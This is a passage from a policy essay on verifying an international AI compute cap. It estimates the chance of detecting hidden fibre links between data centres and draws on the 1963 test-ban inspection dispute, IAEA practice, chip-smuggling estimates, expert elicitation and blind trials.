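Rahman's figures are upper bounds, and a violator may prefer a shorter run. To finish the same training sooner, a scattered operation has to buy more chips and use more sites, which makes it more visible. An operator with two sites already at the cap, however, cannot add chips without another violation, so a shorter run means less training. A 4.5-month run provides less than a fifth of the computing of a two-year run.

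Even so, a short violation may be worthwhile when a long one is not. Suppose the loss from being caught is twice the gain from a two-year violation, so that the threshold is 33%, and the chance of confirmed detection over two years is 34%. Cheating for the full two years is then slightly worse than complying. If the loss is the same for a ten-month violation, the smaller gain lowers the threshold to 17%, ignoring set-up time, but the chance of detection falls to 16%. The violator would therefore do slightly better to cheat for ten months and stop. A verifier should check the threshold for several lengths of violation.

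*Timely inspection and deterrence* models this need for speed with a "critical time", the longest a violation may continue before detection comes too late to serve the agreement's purpose. For AI, Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that finding a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. Late detection also weakens deterrence, because the violator keeps its gain. The threshold then rises from G ÷ (G + L) to G ÷ L, or from 25% to 33% when the loss is three times the gain. When the loss equals the gain, even certain detection leaves the violator no worse off than if it had complied.

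Construction signals are valuable because they come early. In the earlier illustration of a new cable, most of the chance of a cue came from the four months of digging, before the link could carry any data. A verifier that acts on such a cue can prevent the violation. But it may find a penalty harder to justify, since nobody has trained anything yet and the operator can say it was about to register the cable. A patient violator could also build the link, wait to see whether anybody asks, and start training only if nobody does. With leased fibre or carrier capacity, most cues are likely to come later.

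Unpredictable checks can partly make up for late cues. Avenhaus considers a violator whose gain grows steadily until somebody finds the violation, with an inspection at the end of each year that is certain to find it. With only that inspection, the penalty must exceed a full year's gain to deter. Adding an equally reliable inspection during the year reduces the necessary penalty to half a year's gain if the violator can see when it happens, and to 37% of a year's gain if the violator cannot. If the added inspection finds only 70% of violations, the necessary penalty is 59% of a year's gain when the violator can see it and 50% when the violator cannot. An operator will notice inspectors in its building, but the verifier can buy a satellite image or read a carrier's records without the operator knowing when.

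### When the threshold is out of reach

G and L are hard to estimate, and a violator's estimates may differ greatly from the verifier's. A government that expects advanced AI to give it a lasting advantage may consider the gain enormous. If the gain is ten times the loss, the threshold is 91%, higher than any of the illustrative rates. Daley accepts that a large enough lead could be decisive, and adds that the leading country would then have little reason to accept monitoring at all. The countries hardest to deter may therefore be the least likely to join an agreement.

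One pair of linked sites probably offers less than that. In the earlier estimate, the link gave the operator 60% more effective computing than the cap allowed, equivalent to about 14 months of software progress under a strict agreement. A much larger gain would need more links. Joining ten sites takes at least nine links, and if each had an independent 22% chance of confirmed detection, the chance of finding at least one would be 89%. That chance would be lower if one careful operator hid them all, but large violations should still be easier to find than small ones.

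A threatened penalty also has to be believable. Suppose the loss is three times the gain, but other governments impose the penalty and stop the training in only half of confirmed cases. The chance of confirmed detection needed to deter a violator then doubles from 25% to 50%. If they act in only one case in five, even certain detection does not deter. A government can punish a company within its borders fairly easily, but punishing a powerful state may hurt the countries that do it. Daley proposes that the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what will follow, such as closer inspection or the suspension of market access. Milder penalties are more believable, but they also reduce the loss, L.

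Deterrence depends on how likely the leader thinks detection is. If the true chance is 34% but the leader's advisers put it at 10%, the leader will act as if it were 10%. The engineers who propose the link may well be too confident that they can hide it. The verifier can correct this by showing what it can find, though demonstrating a secret method also helps violators avoid it. Inspections and reporting rules have an advantage here because publicizing them does not make them much easier to evade.

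### Three inspections or seven?

Governments have argued before about how much verification is enough. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors. It asked for seven inspections a year in the Soviet Union, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three.

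*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that in 1960 the United States proposed inspecting about 30% of unidentified tremors, or roughly 20 a year in the Soviet Union, and thought this enough to deter cheating on a nuclear test ban. If an inspection always finds the evidence, a 30% chance of inspection deters any government that expects to lose at least 2.3 times as much if caught as it would gain if not caught.

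Better data later reduced the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from about 100 a year to 40. Secretary of State Dean Rusk cited this kind of revision when he explained the figure of seven to senators (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament*, 1963). The Soviet negotiator Nikolai Fedorenko instead argued that the Americans' willingness to halve their quota showed that the old one had no foundation (U.S. State Department, *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*).

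By 1962, American researchers expected only 10 to 15 unidentified tremors above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union each year. Three inspections would have covered 20–30% of them, and seven would have covered 47–70%. The Soviet offer of three was close to sufficient for tests of that size by the American standard of 1960. But the United States now also wanted to ban smaller tests. Smaller earthquakes are far more common, so three inspections would have covered a much lower share of all suspicious events.

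The Soviet numbers also had little to do with seismology. An internal history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968) describes Khrushchev's offer as a political concession. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the American negotiator Arthur Dean had mentioned eight to ten inspections in conversations without an interpreter, and the Soviets apparently understood two to four. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer and refused even one inspection, because it would help American spies. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) reports that he compared American assurances to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room but leave the bacon. The treaty signed that August did not cover underground tests, and negotiators did not complete a comprehensive ban until 1996.

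In 1965 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency calculated that, with better technology, three inspections would detect as much as seven would have in 1963. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, still objected. They thought that secret tests would go unnoticed, so nobody would have a reason to request an inspection, and that such tests could shift the military balance. The agency thought any test small enough to escape notice would probably not matter much. The two sides disagreed partly about how likely a secret test was to produce a cue for an inspection, and partly about how much a violator could gain from tests that produced no cue.

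Daley concludes that each government's figure for inspections in 1963 was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. This is mostly right, though the earthquake data did support a lower American figure. Rusk told the senators that no system could be foolproof and that no particular number of inspections was the key. He thought verification had to deter violations, and that any violation it missed had to be too small to change the military balance.

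Negotiators of a per-site cap could face a similar dispute. In the earlier example of 50 sites with ten owners, innocent pairs under common ownership set off about five false alarms a year. A quota of three challenge inspections would cover at most three of every five alarms. If the verifier could not tell real alarms from false ones, the chance of confirmed detection for existing fibre would fall from 34% to 25%. That would still deter a government that expected to lose more than three times as much if caught as it could gain, but the negotiators would have to judge whether the other government expected losses that large.

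## Where could the numbers come from, and how can they be tested?

The running example gives a 61% chance of a cue and a 34% chance of confirmed detection for existing fibre, but both figures rest on invented rates. To replace them, a verifier could borrow figures from a similar field, count past cases, ask experts, or hide links of its own and see how many its inspectors find. Nuclear inspectors have lacked the same kind of data for decades, and their attempts to work without it are the closest precedent.

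### Borrowing a figure from declared plants

At a declared nuclear plant, inspectors can calculate their chance of noticing missing material. This is harder for secret plants and imports, because a secret plant could be anywhere in the country, evidence of a secret import could be anywhere in the world, and nobody is sure which signs would reveal either. Listner and colleagues said at an IAEA symposium in October 2014 that inspectors had avoided quantifying this kind of detection because people thought it impossible.

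Listner and colleagues needed the numbers anyway for their analysis of acquisition paths. Experts can judge how attractive each step is and what each inspection measure costs, and models exist for how often a measure misses a step at a declared plant. For secret plants, which lack such models, they proposed four ways to estimate that rate.

The simplest source of numbers is an analogy with declared facilities. Inspectors can reach a 90% chance of detection there if they use every measure, so the method assumes 90% for undeclared facilities too. If they use only half the measures, it assumes 45%. Listner and colleagues admit that validating these figures is nearly impossible. The scaling is also odd, because if each half of the measures caught 45% of violations and the halves failed independently, together they would catch about 70%, not 90%.

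A more careful method uses Bayes' rule. The IAEA catalogues the signs that each nuclear activity tends to leave. Analysts could simulate many combinations of these signs, raise an alarm whenever the calculated probability of a secret activity passed a threshold, and count the misses. But this requires a prior probability of secret activity for each state. Using the same prior for every state would be fair but hardly realistic.

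Analysts could also divide the number of missed historical cases by the total, although there are few cases to count. Or they could estimate the errors at each of the five stages of information handling described earlier, which replaces one large guess with several smaller ones.

The paper shows what someone would have to estimate, but it contains no measured detection probability for a secret facility. For a hidden link, analogy would be the most tempting method but also the least trustworthy, because a verifier could easily apply a detection rate for data centres to cables. The Bayesian method would need a catalogue of the signs that links leave, and nobody seems to have compiled one.

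The IAEA may be avoiding probabilities. *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* (Arno, 2022) reports that the agency's presentations suggest targets based on how often staff carry out particular analyses at headquarters and, where possible, visits in the field. A verifier of AI agreements could similarly promise to review permits every month and photograph each likely route every two weeks. Anyone could check whether it had kept that promise, but they would not know how many links the work would catch.

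### What the nuclear record shows

Seven states are known to have pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviews how well inspectors detected their efforts. The standard inspection agreements concentrated on declared sites. Inspectors missed secret facilities that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built under these agreements, as well as research in Yugoslavia and purchases by South Korea. Iraq's secret programme operated in buildings next to declared ones. In North Korea, however, the first inspections revealed that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted.

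If North Korea counts as the one success, the counting method gives a detection rate of one in seven, or 14%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4% to 58%. The rate also comes from a system that its negotiators did not design to find secret facilities.

National intelligence agencies did much of the work of finding undeclared nuclear facilities. Baker identifies four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be such facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it investigated mainly or entirely because of tips from these agencies. In Iraq, inspectors had exceptional powers after the country's defeat in the Gulf War. Without national intelligence, a verifier of AI agreements would therefore lack the source that mattered most in the nuclear cases.

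After the failure in Iraq, many states accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Baker finds no known major failure under this stronger system, but there is also no known case of a state trying to build or run a secret fuel-cycle facility under it. Inspectors did discover undeclared activities in Iran while its protocol applied, which is encouraging. But with so few known attempts, the system could have a clean record at almost any detection rate.

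Every such record also leaves out the violations that nobody ever discovered. Suppose 20 hidden links exist. The verifier finds six, former employees later reveal two more, and twelve stay secret for good. The record would show six detections out of eight known links, or 75%, when the true rate was 30%. (These figures are illustrative, as are the other rates for hidden links in this section.)

Baker gives reasons to think few nuclear programmes have stayed secret. States that want to deter enemies or gain prestige have to let others know about their weapons, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors did. The first reason hardly applies to a hidden link, because a company can show off a new model without revealing how many sites trained it. The undercount could therefore be worse for links than for nuclear programmes.

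A hidden link also resembles a small weapons laboratory more than an enrichment plant. Making weapons material produces detectable emissions or needs large, visible infrastructure, whereas a state can assemble the weapon itself in a small laboratory (Allison and Herzog, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*). Monitoring has therefore focused on the material. At three suspected sites in Iran, inspectors found particles of man-made uranium in samples, which Iran struggled to explain. An unplugged fibre leaves no such residue. However, the verifier knows where both ends of the link are, so the chance of detecting a hidden link could be higher or lower than the 14%.

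### Smuggled chips

AI governance researchers have also estimated activity that people hide. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (computing power measured in H100 chips) into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, and the range has a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. One starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and news investigations allege were diverted from legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. The median estimate was about 530,000.

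The other calculation starts from the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), then added an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. This gave a median of about 700,000. Epoch AI ran both calculations many times, with a random value for each uncertain input, to produce a spread of results. It then averaged the two sets of results, giving more weight to the first.

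The largest uncertainty in the first calculation is the detection rate, which is also the number a verifier of hidden links would want. Epoch AI assumed a rate between 10% and 80% (a footnote gives the upper end as 60%), with a median of 25%. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, so it too relied on analogy. The same observed smuggling implies a total eight times as large at a 10% detection rate as at 80%.

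Two calculations that roughly agree are better than one, but these two are not fully separate because five cases appear in both sets of evidence. Averaging the results also narrowed the final range, which is justified only if the two calculations are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI's total is close to two earlier estimates, but one of those built on the other, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from the older one.

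Comparing two lists of detected links can sometimes provide an estimate of the detection rate. Suppose equipment trackers find 20 hidden links, whistleblowers report ten, and five links are on both lists. The trackers found half of the links that the whistleblowers reported, which suggests that they find about half of all hidden links and that there are about 40 in total. This works only if the two sources are independent. If both mostly catch careless violators, the lists overlap too much and the calculation overestimates the detection rate.

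### Chips hidden before a deal

The AI Futures Project's estimate of diverted computing power, mentioned earlier, is part of a plan for a proposed deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the plan on 9 July. No such deal exists, and the AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the plan, describes how the two governments would find existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and the governments would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC. According to the essay, this would locate 98.5% of the chips, leaving 1.5% that China might have hidden.

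The range of 0.1% to 1.4% quoted earlier comes from a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*. It assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that both governments carry out their plans competently. The range covers diversion that leaves no unambiguous evidence, a standard closer to confirmed detection than to a cue. China could therefore reach the top of the range while American analysts were already suspicious.

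Existing data cannot test this estimate, but they show how much depends on the customer records. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, public information has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them. Private records and inspections would have to close most of the remaining gap. Knowing who owns a chip also does not establish where it is.

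A commenter writing for the project under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates a chance of about 10% that a whole secret programme would reach its goal undetected before 2040, using about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading companies had before the deal. The commenter also puts the chance that the deal would collapse or badly weaken by then at about 50%. These are a small group's judgements, so they are best treated as expert opinion.

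### Asking experts properly

Structured expert elicitation is a way to collect such judgements without letting the most confident person decide the answer. In a typical procedure, each expert studies the same background material and privately gives a lowest, highest and best estimate. The organisers show everyone the estimates without names, and the group discusses the differences. Each expert then privately revises their estimates, and the organisers combine the revised figures.

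Questions put to experts have to be specific. If asked "How likely are we to find a hidden link?", each expert could imagine a different link. A better question would be: "Four inspectors have two days in a hall with 3,000 network ports. One undeclared fibre pair runs inside a cable on the register. In how many of 100 such visits would they find it?" Fibre technicians and data-centre engineers could answer this fairly well, but they may know little about how often a state's secrets get out. That question is better put to people who have worked in intelligence or sanctions enforcement.

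Organisers can test the experts by including questions whose answers they already know, such as how long a particular city took to approve fibre permits. If the true answers fall outside an expert's ranges far more often than they should, the organisers can give that expert's estimates less weight. This checks whether the experts are overconfident in general, but an expert who predicts permit times well may still be bad at predicting whether inspectors will find hidden fibre.

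Averaging can also hide disagreement. If two experts say 10% and two say 70%, the average is 40%, which none of them believes. They may be imagining different violators, in which case the organisers should ask about each kind separately. If the experts still disagree, the organisers should report the full spread of estimates.

### Hiding test links

A blind trial would produce actual data. A test team would hide links at some real data centres, and inspectors would look for them without knowing which sites had one. Some sites should have no hidden link, so that inspectors can't assume there is always one to find and the trial can measure how often they raise false alarms.

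If inspectors find all ten links in a test, the result shows with 95% confidence only that their chance of finding each link is at least 74%. If they find each link independently with probability p, they will find all n links with probability pⁿ. The usual 95% standard rules out any p for which pⁿ is below 5%, so the lowest remaining value is 0.05 to the power 1/n.

| Test links found | What the result supports at 95% confidence |
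|---|---|
| 10 out of 10 | At least 74% |
| 20 out of 20 | At least 86% |
| 29 out of 29 | At least 90% |
| 59 out of 59 | At least 95% |
| 6 out of 10 | Anything from 26% to 88% |

A single miss greatly increases the number of links inspectors must test. To support "at least 90%" with one miss, they would have to find 45 links out of 46. The result of six out of ten is almost useless by itself, since it fits both a system that misses most links and one that catches nearly all of them.

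Nuclear-test monitoring provides a real example. Baker reports that the international sensor network detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. North Korea announced the tests, so the count does not depend on the sensors alone. By the same formula, six detections out of six support a detection rate of at least 61% for tests of that kind.

Testing the false-alarm rate requires even more trials. The earlier examples assumed that each source has a 2% chance of a false alarm about an innocent pair. To show with 95% confidence that this chance is at most 2%, the verifier would need 149 innocent cases in a row without a false alarm.

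The formula applies only if the trials are independent tests of the same thing, a condition that is easy to violate. If one team hides ten links in the same way, inspectors may find all ten or none, and the verifier learns about only one hiding method. If inspectors find all five links that use new cables but none of the five that use carrier capacity, the 50% average describes neither route. Each concealment route needs its own trials, in which several teams hide links without sharing ideas. Three routes with 29 trials each would take 87 trials.

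The best tests would follow each link from start to finish. The test team would apply for permits, lease the fibre, order the transceivers and connect the ports while the verifier's analysts carried on with their normal work. This would show whether the sources miss the same links, which separate tests of each source cannot show. Each link would take up to two years to test, though many could be tested at the same time. A trusted third party should hold a sealed list of the test links from the beginning. Otherwise, a violator caught with a real link could claim it was a test.

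Unlike a real violator, a test team has no security service to protect it and no engineers who risk prison if they talk. It may hide its links less carefully than a violator would, or more cleverly because it knows how the inspectors work. Trials are therefore more useful for measuring what inspectors and analysts can find than for estimating how often insiders would come forward.

### Which input matters most?

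A verifier that has gathered some figures can test how much each one affects the result, most simply by changing one input at a time. The table does this for existing fibre, where the chance of confirmed detection is 34% before any input changes. Most of the ranges are invented, but the range for challenge inspections is what a trial would give if inspectors found seven of ten test links.

| Input (all figures illustrative) | Starting value | Plausible range | Chance of confirmed detection |
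|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection finds the link | 70% | 35–93% | 17–45% |
| A cue leads to a challenge inspection | 80% | 50–95% | 21–40% |
| Cue from routine inspection | 30% | 10–60% | 28–43% |
| Cue from intelligence | 25% | 5–50% | 28–41% |
| Cue from equipment tracking | 15% | 5–30% | 31–38% |
| Cue from records | 10% | 2–20% | 32–36% |
| Cue from imagery | 2% | 0–5% | 34–35% |

The success rate of challenge inspections matters most and is also one of the easiest inputs to measure with trials. If inspectors found 28 of 40 test links, the rate would still be 70%, but its range would shrink to 53–83%, and the chance of confirmed detection would be between 26% and 40%.

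Changing one input at a time understates the total uncertainty, because several inputs could be wrong at once. The chance of confirmed detection is 4% with every input at the bottom of its range and 79% with every input at the top. Both extremes are unlikely, so analysts usually run a simulation like Epoch AI's. If every value within each range is equally likely and the inputs vary independently, the middle 90% of results runs from roughly 15% to 50%. The range is wider if the inputs tend to be low together, as they would against a careful violator.

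Allison and Herzog distinguish between uncertainty that comes from chance and uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. The 34% reflects chance, because some links would escape detection even if every input were right. The range of 15% to 50% reflects lack of knowledge, and more trials would narrow it. If a report gives only the 34%, readers can't tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart.

The analysis can also show how much more testing a decision needs. In the earlier deterrence example, cheating over existing fibre stopped being worthwhile when the chance of confirmed detection exceeded 29%. With the other inputs at their starting values, challenge inspections must find about 60% of links to reach that threshold. Finding seven out of ten is too little evidence to show whether they do. Even if inspectors kept finding 70%, it would take roughly 100 trials to rule out a true rate of 60%.

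### Should the verifier publish a number?

There is a good case for refusing to publish a single figure, because people repeat numbers without their conditions. The AI Futures Project's original estimate is a range that starts at 0.1% and depends on how well two governments perform, but a reader of the Astral Codex Ten essay learns only that 1.5% might be hidden. People would probably also repeat "a 34% chance of detection" without the route, period and assumptions behind it. Opponents of an agreement could quote it as proof that two in three violators escape, and a violator could use separate figures for each route to choose the safest one.

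Researchers can also reason about detection without claiming to know its probability. Allison and Herzog compare the ability to hide nuclear weapons work with the ability to detect it by giving them abstract scores, which start at 20 and 50. They describe the model as a way to organise thinking, not a prediction. This avoids false precision, but nobody could use the scores to decide whether ten more inspectors would be worth the cost.

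Listner and colleagues reply that an inspectorate has to divide its budget between declared and undeclared facilities, and so needs an explicit reason for how it does so. Even if a verifier refuses to estimate detection rates, its spending choices imply some. Suppose satellite images and routine inspections cost the same and the verifier has to cut one. At the earlier illustrative rates, cutting the images lowers the chance of a cue by 11 percentage points for a new cable and 1 point for existing fibre. Cutting the inspections lowers it by 7 points for a new cable and 17 for existing fibre. If violators use only these two routes, keeping the images makes sense only if at least 80% of violators would lay a new cable. An official who keeps the images has in effect accepted those figures or others that favour images, and writing the figures down lets colleagues object to them.

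This argument supports making the estimate more strongly than it supports publishing all of it. The verifier could publish an overall range, the assumptions behind it (the violator, period and type of detection), the results of its trials, and the input that affects the range most. It could keep the rates for particular sites and routes confidential and let technical experts from each party check them.
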